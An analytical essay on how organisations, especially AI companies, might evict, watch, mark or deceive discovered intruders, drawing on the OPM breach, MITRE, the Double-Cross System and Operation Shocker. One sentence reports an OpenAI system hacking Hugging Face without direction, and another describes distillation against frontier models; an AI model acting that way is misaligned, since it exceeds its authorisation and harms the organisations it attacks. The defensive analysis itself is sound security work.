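# Deceiving a discovered intruder: doctored technology, decoys and misleading AI research

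## What a defender can do about an intruder it has found

An organisation that discovers a spy or hacker in its systems usually tries to remove the intruder. But intelligence services, and more recently computer security teams, have sometimes left intruders in place to watch them, planted marked files to see where the files turned up, or supplied false material for them to steal. Companies that develop advanced AI now face the same decision, since their models and research are worth stealing and foreign states have the means to try.

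Suppose such a company learns that a foreign intelligence service has been reading its research servers for five months. The service has copied design documents and experiment logs, and the security team cannot yet tell whether it copied anything else. The company's one advantage is that the service does not know it has been discovered. The company could easily lose this advantage by locking an account or sending a worried message over a system that the intruder also reads.

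Real cases come close to this. *US Warns of 'Catastrophic' Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that the security company F5 found state hackers with "long-term, persistent access" to some of its systems. The hackers had taken portions of its source code and details of flaws that F5 was still working on. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, researchers who reported on AI data centres in 2025 thought that the leading AI laboratories had improved their security somewhat, but that it remained "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks". *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (AsiaOne, 2026) relays a December 2026 New York Times report, citing US officials, that hackers tied to China were suspected of using AI tools to breach several American agencies, including sensitive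 networks of the CIA and FBI.

### Persistent access

An intruder has persistent access when it can keep coming back, often by more than one route, without breaking in again. Incident responders measure this by dwell time, the number of days between the first break-in and its discovery. In the cases that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated during 2025, the median dwell time was 14 days overall, but 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities (Kutscher 2026, *M-Trends 2026*).

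Some spies put their software on routers and similar equipment, where ordinary security tools do not run. One such program, BRICKSTORM, has gone undetected for nearly 400 days and routinely survived reboots and clean-up. After that long, a company that keeps its logs for the standard 90 days will have no record of how the intruder got in and only a partial record of what it reached. Mandiant's clients found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52 per cent of cases. In the rest, someone outside the company knew before they did, so the victim was never the only one who knew the intruder had been found.

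An intruder is any person, group or AI agent with unauthorised, continuing access to an organisation's systems or staff. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for the benefit of China (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI systems had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, without anyone directing it to (CBS News, *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*).

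### What the intruder could take

An AI company's research servers hold, roughly, its models, methods and plans. The plans include what the company intends to build next, which experiments failed and how much computing power it has ordered. Models and methods differ in how a thief can steal them and in what the thief can do with them afterwards.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense and pays only the much smaller cost of running the model. The thief also needs a description of the model's architecture, but might be able to work it out from the weights. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes,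 so a defender has some chance of noticing or blocking the transfer. The defender can also keep the weights on a few guarded servers.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better, or cheaper to train or run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND (2026), is about how to guard these insights. In the paper, the term covers designs and recipes for the first round of training, methods for improving a model after that round, and ways of running it more cheaply or getting better answers from it, but not the weights or the raw data.

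Insights are harder to contain than weights. Many are small enough to leak in conversation. Participants in the RAND workshop said that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a party conversation. The same training recipe may also be in code, an internal document, a slide and the heads of the people who wrote it, and each copy can be stolen in a different way. A company can order that weights never leave its servers, so that an employee's stolen laptop holds no copy, but it cannot restrict ideas that way when its engineers need them for their daily work. Outsiders can even infer some insights by studying how a finished product behaves.

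Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, six of which add to RAND's earlier list of ways to steal weights, including drawing out a talkative employee and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts they consulted worried most about human sources. Only twenty were consulted, but they agreed on this much more than on the value of costly physical defences. Some of the most valuable insights are also among the easiest to pass on.

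The two kinds of theft also differ in how soon and for how long they are useful. Stolen weights are useful at once, but they are a single model that will become outdated. A stolen insight is useful only after the thief builds something with it, which takes computing power, data and skilled engineers, but it can then improve every later model the thief trains. The RAND researchers give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had stolen this method before publication would still have needed a model to run, but could have made any language model it trained much more usable.

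Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a historical estimate that gives a sense of how valuable such knowledge is in aggregate. Across language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. That is nearly a threefold gain per year. At that rate, a laboratory two years behind in its methods, but otherwise equal, would have needed about eight times as much computing power as the leader. The estimate stops in 2023, so it does not establish the pace since then. It is also an average over many improvements, so it cannot show the value of any single secret.

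Rivals tend to catch up even without theft. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, starts from the observation that an AI capability usually gets cheaper to copy once somebody has shown it is possible, because chips and methods improve and know-how spreads. A thief therefore gains mostly time, which a defender might hope to take away.

### Evict, watch, mark or mislead

The company with the intruder on its servers can evict it. This means removing all of the intruder's access at once, so the company has to know every route in before it starts. A partial attempt warns the intruder and leaves it a way back. Even after a complete eviction, the foreign service keeps what it has stolen, and the company loses the chance to find out more about who sent the intruder and what they wanted.

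The defender can instead leave the intruder's access open and record what the intruder does with it. For this the security team needs monitoring that the intruder will not notice, and a way to keep the most valuable files out of reach without making their absence obvious. The team weighs what it learns against what the intruder takes or damages in the meantime, a comparison usually called intelligence gain and loss.

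A less demanding option is to use canary data, which is planted or individually marked data whose use or reappearance reveals a theft and may show its source. The company has to put it where the intruder will look and have a way to notice when it resurfaces. This gives up little, but the company may not learn much, because a rival can read a marked document and never visibly use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend marked variants of training recipes at the fourth of their five security levels, which is meant to stop most operations by leading state services. This is the only deceptive measure among those they add for protecting insights.

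Misleading the intruder is the most demanding option. The company, or its government, lets the intruder find false material and hopes that the rival will act on it. The material might be an invented result, a training recipe that does not work, or doctored technology, which is a product, design or program that appears to work but has been altered to fail or mislead after someone steals it. The best-known precedent is the Farewell operation of the 1980s, in which the United States reportedly fed doctored technology to Soviet collectors. The defender needs everything that watching requires, as well as people able to produce convincing false research, a good idea of what the rival already knows, and secrecy that may have to last for years. It must also give up some true information as bait and accept further losses for every week it delays eviction.

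A defender can combine these options, but the order matters. A company can watch an intruder first and evict it later. Eviction shows the intruder that it has been discovered, so the company then has little hope of watching or fooling it by the same route.

Eviction also does not stop a rival that never breaks in. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) described a warning from the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA that AI companies based in China were using distillation against leading American models. Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another, with or without permission. It requires only the ability to question the model and collect its answers.

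### Detecting, learning and harming

Deception can serve different purposes, each with its own test of success. *What is AE* (2022), a short guide to "adversary engagement" by the American non-profit MITRE, lists three: detecting intruders, gathering intelligence from them, and raising the cost and lowering the value of their operations.

A company can put a folder of false training recipes on its server to detect intruders. No employee has a reason to open the folder, so an alarm goes off when somebody does. The intruder has then been detected, even if they realize a minute later that the recipes are false.

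Learning about the intruder takes longer, because the intruder has to stay and keep working. Defenders often arrange this with a decoy system, or honeypot, which is a fake machine, account or network with no legitimate users, set up for attackers to break into while the defender watches. MITRE reports that in nine operations on its own networks, its staff had found about two technical traces per operation before engaging the intruder, and collected an average of about 40 new pieces of intelligence afterwards. The difference is large, although MITRE promotes the method and the count doesn't measure how much each piece mattered.

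Harming the rival laboratory takes several more steps. The hacker must carry the recipes home, and engineers there must believe them, build on them, and keep believing them long enough to be set back. The defender now has to fool specialists judging whether an idea works, not just a hacker judging whether a server looks real. MITRE has a more modest harm in mind. An intruder who suspects planted files has to question whether anything it took is genuine, which wastes its effort and makes the real files less valuable to it. Success at this is only weak evidence that a defender could set back another country's AI programme, which is a far larger aim.

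### The argument for feeding a rival

The case for trying anyway starts from the weakness of eviction. The most capable services that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider can put the equivalent of 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion into a single operation. A service of that sort will come back after an eviction, and next time the company may not notice. If the intruder instead brings home a recipe that fails after two months on a large computing cluster, its owner has lost the two months and the computing power. The owner also has reason to doubt everything else from the same source, including the true secrets stolen earlier. On this view the company or its government should leave the intruder where it is and supply it with misleading models or research. The conclusion needs six premises, all of them together:

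1. **The defender sees and controls all of the intruder's access.** The intruder then depends on a controlled channel, a route to the rival's intelligence service whose contents the defender chooses. It has no second route by which to fetch the genuine version of a document and compare.

2. **The rival will believe the material at an acceptable price in truth.** False information seldom travels alone. The defender sends feed material with it, true information that makes the rival believe the rest, and the premise is that the defender can afford the amount required.

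3. **The rival cannot cheaply test it.** A test here is anything the rival could do before committing serious resources, such as a small training run, a check against published work or a question to another source.

4. **It harms the rival more than it helps.** The sum has to include the feed material, whatever is useful in a deliberately weakened model or recipe, and everything the intruder takes while the operation runs.

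5. **The harm stays with the rival.** The false material does not find its way back into the defender's own research, and a flawed system that the rival builds from it does not injure the people who use that system or live near it.

6. **Someone has the authority to do it without deceiving people entitled to the truth.** Those people could include the company's own researchers, its investors, its regulators and allied governments.

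The premises are linked. A larger share of true material makes the second easier to satisfy and the fourth harder. The third requires a flaw hidden well enough to get past the rival's tests, and the rival's customers are also unlikely to find such a flaw before it hurts them, which bears on the fifth.

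## Watching an intruder instead of evicting it

A defender that leaves an intruder in place needs to see all of the intruder's access, even if it never plants a false document. Otherwise, the intruder may take files through a route the defender isn't watching. Watching an intruder is therefore an early test of the case for deception. Defenders have tried it often, and some of the results are public.

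Watching an intruder is worthwhile if the intelligence gained outweighs the intelligence lost. The AI company in the earlier example might learn which tools the foreign service uses and how it gets in. It might also learn what the service searches for, which hints at what the rival's laboratories lack. Meanwhile, the service continues to copy design documents. It may also collect passwords and network maps, which do little immediate harm but make later thefts easier. The company will tend to underestimate its losses because it can count only the ones it sees.

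### Why responders wait

Suppose the company's security team finds that the service is using a stolen employee account, and disables the account the same afternoon. If the service also has software on a router and a contractor's password, it still has two ways in, and it now knows that somebody has noticed. It can change the tools that the team has learned to recognise, lie low for a few months, or copy everything within reach before it loses more access. If the team had waited ten days, it might have found all three routes and closed them in one night.

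For this reason, the NSA and its partner agencies urged organisations in August 2025 to understand all of an intruder's access before doing anything the intruder could see. The full advisory, the FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), states that eviction measures may change as "ongoing coordinated operations dictate". The best time for one victim to act may therefore depend on what the agencies are doing about the same intruder elsewhere.

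A team that is waiting only to evict an intruder properly can stop once it believes it has found every route, but watching for intelligence has no natural end because there is always more to learn.

Current American guidance leaves the choice to the responders. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tells organisations to balance the need to recover quickly against the sometimes conflicting need to observe the attacker or investigate more thoroughly. It is more cautious about redirecting an attacker to a sandbox, an isolated system where staff can watch what the attacker does. It says the team should talk to its lawyers first, and that the delay in stopping the attacker "can be dangerous", since the attacker could gain further access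 or reach other systems. It also warns that a superficial search for the extent of an intrusion may let it continue indefinitely on machines nobody is monitoring.

The 2012 edition that this guidance replaced, NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, was stricter. It accepted sandboxing as the only way to watch an attacker and said other ways "should not be used". It warned that an organisation that knew of a compromise and let it continue "may be liable" if the attacker used the compromised system to attack others. It also said that delayed containment "is dangerous", where the 2025 guidance says it "can be". The 2025 passage on sandboxes omits both the prohibition and the sentence about liability. This change in wording does not change anyone's legal exposure, and the guidance still advises consulting lawyers.

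The newer guidance is less favourable to watching an intruder in one respect. In 2012 NIST classed sandboxing as "a form of containment", whereas Nelson and colleagues say it delays containment. The newer description seems right, because an intruder in a sandbox may still have a password that works on the real network, and would not be contained until somebody cancelled it.

Responders also have to tolerate intruders for longer than they used to. Nelson and colleagues recall that most organisations recovered from an incident within a day or two at the time of the earlier edition. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so an intruder is likely to remain for some of that time whether or not the defender wants it to.

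### The breach at the Office of Personnel Management

In 2014 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) held the files from background investigations for security clearances, which record applicants' debts, drug use and psychiatric treatment, among other things. On 20 March 2014 US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, told OPM that data was leaving its network, according to Krebs on Security (2016), a security news site that drew on a report by the majority staff of the House Oversight Committee. The data left between 10 p.m. and 10 a.m., when few people were at work to notice.

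OPM and US-CERT decided to watch the intruder and gather counterintelligence. OPM monitored its movements for two months with help from the FBI, the NSA and others, as described in CBS News' *Report slams government agency for missed opportunities before hack*. During that time the intruder copied documents about the systems that held the background files. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016), a witness who had worked on the response told investigators that the documents would give an attacker "more familiarity with how the systems are architected", and that some might contain the names of accounts and machines.

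On 7 May another intruder logged in without OPM's knowledge. It used credentials belonging to KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background investigations for OPM, and installed malware that let it return. The committee's staff called the intruder under observation Hacker X1 and the new one Hacker X2.

Later that month the staff watching X1 saw it install keystroke-recording software on the computers of several database administrators. With their passwords it could have reached the background files, so OPM and the Department of Homeland Security decided to evict it. Jeff Wagner, who ran OPM's security operations, later told investigators that "the risk of kicking them out too early had come and gone", and that the danger by then was letting the intruder stay too long. Officials called the eviction the "Big Bang". Over a long weekend they reset administrators' accounts, replaced the user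 accounts X1 had compromised, and took affected machines offline. OPM completed the operation on 27 May, 68 days after the notice, and was confident it had worked.

It had worked against X1, but X2, which had been inside for twenty days, kept its access. In June X2 reached servers that supported background investigations, and probably the agency's mainframe. An official timeline published in FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015) dates the first theft of background files to 3 July, 37 days after the Big Bang. On 11 July, while the copying was under way, OPM (2014) said in a notice that neither it nor US-CERT had identified any loss of personal information. In October X2 moved on to a Department of the Interior data centre that held OPM's personnel records, which it took on 15 December. It appears to have taken fingerprint data around 26 March 2015.

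OPM discovered X2 on 15 April 2015, 343 days after it entered. A decryption tool OPM had installed in December picked up odd encrypted traffic, and a contractor's employee traced the traffic to a web address registered to Steve Rogers, Captain America's real name. By 24 April OPM believed it had evicted X2. A former Homeland Security official who saw the timeline told FCW that it is easier to be sure the malware is gone than to be sure the hackers are.

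X2 had taken background files on 21.5 million people, with fingerprints for 5.6 million of them, and the personnel records of 4.2 million current and former employees, according to the *Cyber Aware Case Study* from the ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies. Officials and outside experts widely blamed hackers working for China. The CIA did most of its own background checks separately, so a foreign service could look for CIA officers by checking which supposed State Department staff in Beijing were missing from OPM's files. The CIA withdrew a number of officers from the embassy there, according to a Washington Post report cited by Krebs on Security. The committee's staff conceded that the full loss will remain unknown because OPM kept poor logs, in a passage quoted in Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016).

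Watching X1 instead of evicting it in March did not by itself cause the larger theft. X2 entered with a valid password seven weeks after the notice, and evicting X1 earlier would not have cancelled that password. According to the committee's staff, a second proof of identity for remote logins would have shut X2 out. Federal rules had long required this, but OPM adopted it only in early 2015.

Watching X1 may have helped X2, though. The House Oversight Committee's staff thought the two breaches were probably connected and possibly coordinated, and if so, X2 may have used the documents that X1 took. How much watching is to blame for that theft depends on when it happened. The committee's timeline and the ODNI both place it during the monitoring. Jason Chaffetz, the committee's chairman, seems to have disagreed. Dark Reading's *OPM breach two waves of attacks likely connected congressional probe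 concludes* reports him as saying that the attackers had their "roadmap" of the network before the March notice arrived. If so, X1 had less left to take, and watching it did OPM less harm.

The more general failure was that OPM treated X1 as the only intruder. If it had assumed after 27 May that someone else might be inside, it would have had 37 days to look before the theft of the background files began. It is unclear whether it would have found anything. In the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016), Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, rejected much of the majority's account and argued that nobody, in the intelligence agencies or elsewhere, had detected the attackers. Tools that OPM itself had deployed eventually caught them. Cummings meant this as a defence of the agency, but it is discouraging for anyone who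 hopes to control all of an intruder's access. OPM missed X2 for twenty days even though it had expert help and was watching its network unusually closely.

OPM's approach also went against the NIST guidance of the time. OPM watched X1 on its working network, which held the files it most wanted to protect. X1 extended its access, as the 2012 edition of the guidance had warned an intruder might.

### MITRE's intruder

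MITRE, the non-profit that promotes adversary engagement, had a better experience. Schuh (2020), in *The Cyberspace Advantage*, recounts that "many years ago" MITRE found an advanced intruder in its own network and created an environment where staff could follow the intruder's movements and record its techniques. MITRE then shared what it had learned so that other organisations could defend themselves. Some of them wondered how MITRE knew so much, since nobody had publicly reported a break-in there.

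The important difference from OPM is that MITRE created a place to watch the intruder. An intruder there has less to steal, so staff can let it stay longer. But Schuh doesn't say when this happened, what the intruder had taken before MITRE found it, or how staff ruled out another route. The story is a success partly because MITRE noticed no second intruder like OPM's Hacker X2. OPM could have told a similar story about X1 in the summer of 2014, before it discovered X2.

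Some of the benefit in MITRE's case went to others, who received warnings without taking any of the risk. Most of the harm in OPM's case fell on the millions of people described in the stolen files, who had no say in whether the agency watched or evicted the intruder. A defender that counts only its own gains and losses can therefore evict too soon or watch for too long. As the recipients' curiosity suggests, a warning detailed enough to be useful may also reveal that its sender is watching somebody, and an intruder who is reading a recipient's mail will find out too.

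### A weekly calculation

The decision is easier to examine one week at a time. Let *g* be the value of what the defender expects to learn by watching for another week, and *l* the loss it knows it will suffer. Let *q* be the chance that somebody uses a second route that week which the defender has not seen, and *D* the loss if they do. Watching for another week pays only while

*g* > *l* + *qD*.

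Suppose the AI company values another week of watching the intruder at $2 million and expects to lose $0.5 million through the access it can see. It also estimates a 10 per cent chance of a theft by an unseen route, which would do $20 million of damage. The expected loss from such a theft is 0.1 × $20 million, or $2 million. This brings the total expected loss to $2.5 million, more than the week of watching is worth, so the company should evict the intruder.

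The company might move the intruder into a decoy system, where there is nothing real to steal. This lowers *l* but doesn't change *qD*, because the decoy doesn't affect a route that the company has not found. Even if the decoy reduced the known loss to zero, the company would only break even. The table shows what happens if the decoy leaves a known loss of $0.1 million, and what it would take to change the answer.

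| Situation | *g* | *l* | *q* | *D* | *l* + *qD* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder on the working network | 2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 20 | 2.5 | Evict |
| Intruder moved into a decoy | 2 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 20 | 2.1 | Evict |
| Decoy, after a search that halves *q* | 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 20 | 1.1 | Watch |
| The same, with a more valuable secret at risk | 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 100 | 5.1 | Evict |

Searching for other routes helps more here than the decoy does. It also produces some of the gain, because a newly found route is among the most useful things a team can learn by waiting. This is why the agencies' advice to understand all of the access first makes sense. But *g* tends to fall as the weeks pass and the intruder repeats itself, while the hidden risk accumulates. If the risk is 10 per cent a week and the weeks are treated as independent, the chance of at least one such theft is about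 65 per cent over ten weeks, slightly longer than OPM watched X1.

Strictly, *q* should cover only the routes that an eviction would close. A thorough eviction resets every password and rebuilds suspect machines, so it can shut out intruders that nobody has identified. It will not stop an employee who is passing secrets to a foreign service by hand. The company bears that risk whether it watches or evicts, so the risk is no reason to stop watching. But such an employee could also supply the real research for comparison, which is a reason not to start feeding the intruder a false version.

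All four numbers are guesses, and *q* is the least reliable. OPM's mistake was, in effect, to assume that *q* was close to zero. *D* is also hard to know in advance, but OPM's bills give some idea of its scale. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) puts the agency's contract to protect the first 4.2 million victims from identity theft at $20 million, the same as *D* in the example. The government bought protection for the other 21.5 million through an arrangement with an estimated value of $500 million, although other agencies could draw on it too. Neither figure includes the cost of the CIA's withdrawal of officers. If *D* were $500 million and the other figures were those in the table's first row, watching would pay only if *q* were below 0.3 per cent a week, and it is hard to see how any security team could be sure of that.

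An AI company with one secret worth far more than everything else on its servers is in much the same position. It could reasonably watch an intruder for a week or two while it looks for the intruder's other ways in. To justify watching for months, it would first have to move that secret somewhere the intruder could not reach.

### Saving a deception for high stakes

The weekly calculation leaves out one benefit of waiting. While the intruder believes itself undetected, the defender can still surprise it later, when more may be at stake. The political scientist Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, analysed when to use double agents, broken codes and other means of deceiving an opponent. Using them usually risks revealing them, so their owner has to decide whether the present occasion is important enough.

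Axelrod's solution is to wait until the stakes reach a certain threshold and then act. He illustrates it with a dice game in which a higher roll stands for higher stakes. A player who accepts any roll wins $7 on average. Waiting for a three or higher gives the best average, $8.25, while waiting for a six loses $3 on average. These values fit a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and the player finally collects $3 for every spot on the die. Waiting for a higher roll helps only until the extra rolls cost more than the higher roll adds.

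For a defender with an intruder on its network, the price of a roll corresponds to *l* + *qD*, the weekly cost of leaving the intruder in place. If a roll cost $1, the best rule would be to wait for at least a five. At $6, it would be to take anything above a one. A live intruder is expensive to keep, unlike a broken code, so the defender should accept a less important occasion sooner.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to hacking tools, with two quantities that apply equally well to a deception. Persistence (*P*) is the chance that the resource will still work next period if its owner leaves it alone. Stealth (*S*) is the chance that it will still work after its owner has used it. If *T* is the threshold, *s* the present stakes, *G*(*T*) the average gain when the stakes reach the threshold, and *w* the present value of a dollar one period away, the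 value *V* of the resource is

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × (*G*(*T*) + *wSV*) + Pr(*s* < *T*) × *wPV*.

The first part covers periods when the owner uses the resource, and the second covers periods when it waits. If stakes from one to six are equally likely, *w* is 0.9 and stealth is half of persistence, the best threshold for a resource with 10 per cent persistence is one, so its owner should use it at once. The best threshold rises to three at 80 per cent persistence and four at 100 per cent. Greater stealth lowers the threshold because the owner is more likely to be able to use the resource again. Rare but very large stakes raise the threshold.

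A secret watch on an intruder probably won't last long. The intruder may notice the monitoring, or an outsider who knows of the break-in may make it public. OPM acknowledged its 2014 breach that July only because the press had already reported it. Legal duties to report a breach could shorten the watch further.

The same reasoning applies to the intruder. Axelrod and Iliev wrote mainly about attackers, and an attacker with a spare route into a network has good reason to leave it unused until something valuable comes within reach. Several quiet weeks are therefore weak evidence that no such route exists, because the stakes may have been too low for the intruder to use it. A defender that lowers *q* after each quiet week could be most confident just before the theft.

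In wartime, it may be worth saving a deception for a single battle. Axelrod credits William R. Harris with pointing out that in peacetime there is reason to use it earlier, to influence what the other side invests in. If important events are years apart, and the resource behind the deception is as likely to fail in a quiet year as in a busy one, it will probably be gone before the next event. Feeding false research to a rival AI laboratory would be a deception of this kind, meant to influence where the rival puts its chips and engineers. The start of a very large training run might be the one occasion worth waiting for, if the defender could tell when the rival was about to begin it.

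## Double agents and the price of being believed

A deception saved for an important occasion is useless if the rival no longer trusts its source by then. Intelligence services have often built that trust through one kind of controlled channel, the double agent, a spy who seems to work for one side while the other decides what the spy reports.

To deceive a rival through such a channel, the defender needs to supply true information good enough to make the rival trust the false information sent with it. The defender must also control the rival's other sources, or at least know what they report, since any of them could contradict the lie. It also needs feedback on what the rival believes, because otherwise it cannot tell whether the rival has seen through the deception.

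A defender that only knows what a rival wants to steal is in a much weaker position. It can plant a false version of each item, but the rival may get a genuine one elsewhere and compare the two. The Farewell operation had this weakness.

### The Double-Cross System

Britain came close to having all three in the Second World War, when its security service, MI5, ran German spies as double agents. Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the committee that supervised the agents. In 1945 he wrote a secret report that was later published as *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972). He claimed that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country" from the fall of France until Allied armies returned there in 1944.

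The claim covered only spies. Germany also learned about Britain from aerial photographs, intercepted radio messages, prisoners, newspapers and neutral embassies, so a false report had to fit whatever these might show. But geography made new spies fairly easy to catch, because after June 1940 travellers could enter Britain legitimately only through Sweden or Portugal.

Masterman's group was called the Twenty Committee because the Roman numeral XX is a double cross. It met weekly from January 1941 to May 1945. Its initial instructions, which HistoryNet quotes, were to keep the agents "sufficiently well fed with accurate information". No message could go to Germany without written approval. If the Germans asked about an airfield, MI5 sent the agent or a substitute to see what a spy could see there without being caught. Officers drafted a report, and the Air Ministry might cross out three-quarters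 of it. The officers then made up the rest as best they could and resubmitted the report for approval. They also indexed everything each agent had said, because a group of officers is more likely than a lone spy to forget earlier lies.

Double agents usually had to give away only a modest amount of true information to be believed, in Masterman's judgement, and careful timing could reduce its value to the enemy. MI5's *Agent GARBO* describes how Juan Pujol, a Spaniard with 27 imaginary sub-agents, reported a convoy leaving Scotland for the North African landings of November 1942. His letter carried a postmark from well before the landings, but MI5 had timed it to arrive too late to be of use. The Germans regretted the delay and called his reports "magnificent".

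MI5 retired a double agent called FATHER in 1943 because the Germans asked him such good questions that no reply was both safe and plausible. The Americans had similar trouble with Juan Frutos, whom they captured in Cherbourg in July 1944 and ran as DRAGOMAN. Cowden's *OSS Double-Agent Operations in World War II* recounts that the committee that cleared his messages withheld so much information that by October the messages had become long and evasive. Frutos had to explain why he could not describe troops passing through the harbour in plain sight. The Germans still praised him and sent more detailed questions, so an agent who is given little to report can keep his handler's trust for a while, at least if the handler is credulous.

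Much of the feedback came from codebreaking. In 1945 Masterman could refer only to "secret sources", but Cowden names them as ULTRA, the decrypted German radio traffic. It included messages between German intelligence stations, so MI5 could see that its agents' reports had reached Berlin and whether anyone there believed them. Andrew, in *MI5 in World War II*, calls the codebreakers' support "indispensable". MI5 also studied how much the Germans paid the agents and what they asked them. For example, the Germans did not ask about the artificial harbours being built for the invasion of France, which suggested that they knew little about them.

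Even so, MI5 did not realise for years how complete its control was. It cleared many messages on the assumption that undiscovered German spies might be checking them, and Masterman later thought this caution had wasted opportunities. That criticism relies on hindsight. One recruit had been told to expect a German contact at a London hotel, and MI5 could not have known at the time how many such contacts existed.

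The committee saved its agents' credibility for the invasion of France. Masterman thought that a naval officer in charge of an agent would have used the agent too early, perhaps to protect a single ship, and that MI5 was better able to wait. In 1944 the agents reported a large army group in south-east England, much of it imaginary, which appeared to threaten the Calais area. On 9 June, three days after the Normandy landings, GARBO reported that 75 divisions had been in Britain at the time of the landings. The real number was about 50. He added that none of the south-eastern army group had taken part, so the main attack was probably still to come.

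German commanders then held back troops that might have gone to Normandy. Masterman counted seven divisions that stayed near Calais for a fortnight. MI5 gives a total of 21 for July and August, but this seems to include every division stationed there, not just those that would otherwise have left. The agents were not solely responsible, since the Allies also used false radio traffic and dummy landing craft, and Hitler had thought all along that Calais was the most likely target. But a captured German map from May showed the imaginary divisions, and Masterman attributed much of the map to the agents' reports.

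The true parts of these reports continued to support the deception after the landings. As real divisions reached France, the Germans took prisoners from units that the agents had correctly described, which made the imaginary units more believable. The Germans did not blame GARBO when the second invasion never came. They awarded him the Iron Cross and seem to have concluded that the Allies had changed their plans because Normandy had gone so well.

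The operation nearly failed a month before the landings. A German intelligence officer in Lisbon, whom the British called ARTIST, had been helping them and knew that one of their main agents, TRICYCLE, was under British control. In early May the Germans tricked him into leaving Portugal and took him to Germany, presumably for interrogation. MI5 had to stop using TRICYCLE and his group. If the Germans had learned the truth, they could have treated the other agents' messages as deception and worked out from them where the Allies would land. Masterman thought the British escaped mainly because the invasion came before the Germans had made sense of the case, and he did not expect anyone to be so lucky again.

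### How much trust a true report buys

A true report is good evidence that an agent is honest only if a controlled agent would have been unlikely to send it. Let *h* be the chance that an honest agent would send a particular report, and *c* the chance that a controlled one would. A rival that reasons carefully should multiply its odds that the agent is honest by *h*/*c*.

Suppose a rival thinks an agent is equally likely to be honest or controlled by the defender, then receives three independent reports, each of which an honest agent would send 60 per cent of the time. If a controlled agent would send each report 55 per cent of the time, the rival's confidence that the agent is honest rises from 50 to only 56 per cent. If a controlled agent would send each one just 30 per cent of the time, it rises to 89 per cent. The defender should therefore gain little trust by releasing facts it gives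 up easily, and to gain more it would have to release those it most wants to keep secret.

The Germans were often more trusting than this. An officer in the Abwehr, their military intelligence service, owed much of his standing to the agents he had recruited, and tended to defend them against doubts in Berlin. MI5 once ran an agent badly on purpose so that the Germans would notice he was under British control and think the other agents genuine by comparison, but they kept trusting him.

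Soviet intelligence made the opposite mistake with the Cambridge Five, Britons who secretly worked for it. They supplied so much good material that in 1943 their Soviet superiors decided it must be a British deception. According to Andrew, the superiors did not accept the reports as genuine until a few months before the Normandy landings. A defender may therefore give away valuable secrets and still not be believed.

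It also matters who seems to have found the agent. The Germans almost always ignored promising recruits whom MI5 put in their way, though they trusted weaker agents they had found themselves. But a service sometimes accepts an agent it is offered. In 1987 the KGB offered the CIA an officer named Aleksandr Zhomov to help protect Aldrich Ames, its own spy in the agency. The CIA accepted Zhomov, and he became an important channel for disinformation, as Orleans recounts in *Beautiful in Another Context*. Still, a defender has an advantage if it can let the rival make the discovery, as the FBI did in a case that lasted more than twenty years.

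### Operation Shocker

In 1959 the FBI asked an army sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, to play volleyball on Thursday nights at a YMCA near the White House. A Soviet military intelligence officer played there too, and after six months he invited Cassidy to dinner. In C-SPAN's *Cassidy's Run* (2000), the journalist David Wise explains that the Soviets never seriously suspected Cassidy because they thought they had found him themselves.

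Over the next two decades Cassidy gave the Soviets 45,000 pages of documents, many marked secret. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had approved every document. In return the FBI learned how Soviet intelligence communicated with its agents and identified ten Soviet spies. Two FBI agents died in a plane crash in 1977 while following one of the spies.

Between 1962 and 1969 Cassidy worked at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, where the United States developed nerve agents, and the government used him for a more ambitious deception. American scientists had made a deadly nerve agent, referred to as GJ, that was too unstable to keep in a weapon. Cassidy passed the formula to the Soviets, and the government hoped their chemists would waste years and a lot of money trying to make it useful.

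Some people think this backfired. Penguin Random House, which published Wise's book, describes the operation as a ploy that "could have spurred" Moscow to create the world's most powerful nerve gas. An account in Lobster's *Cold War Stories* says it did lead the Soviets to develop more lethal weapons. The weapon usually mentioned is Novichok, a nerve agent that the Soviet scientist Vil Mirzayanov described as ten times more powerful than anything in the American arsenal.

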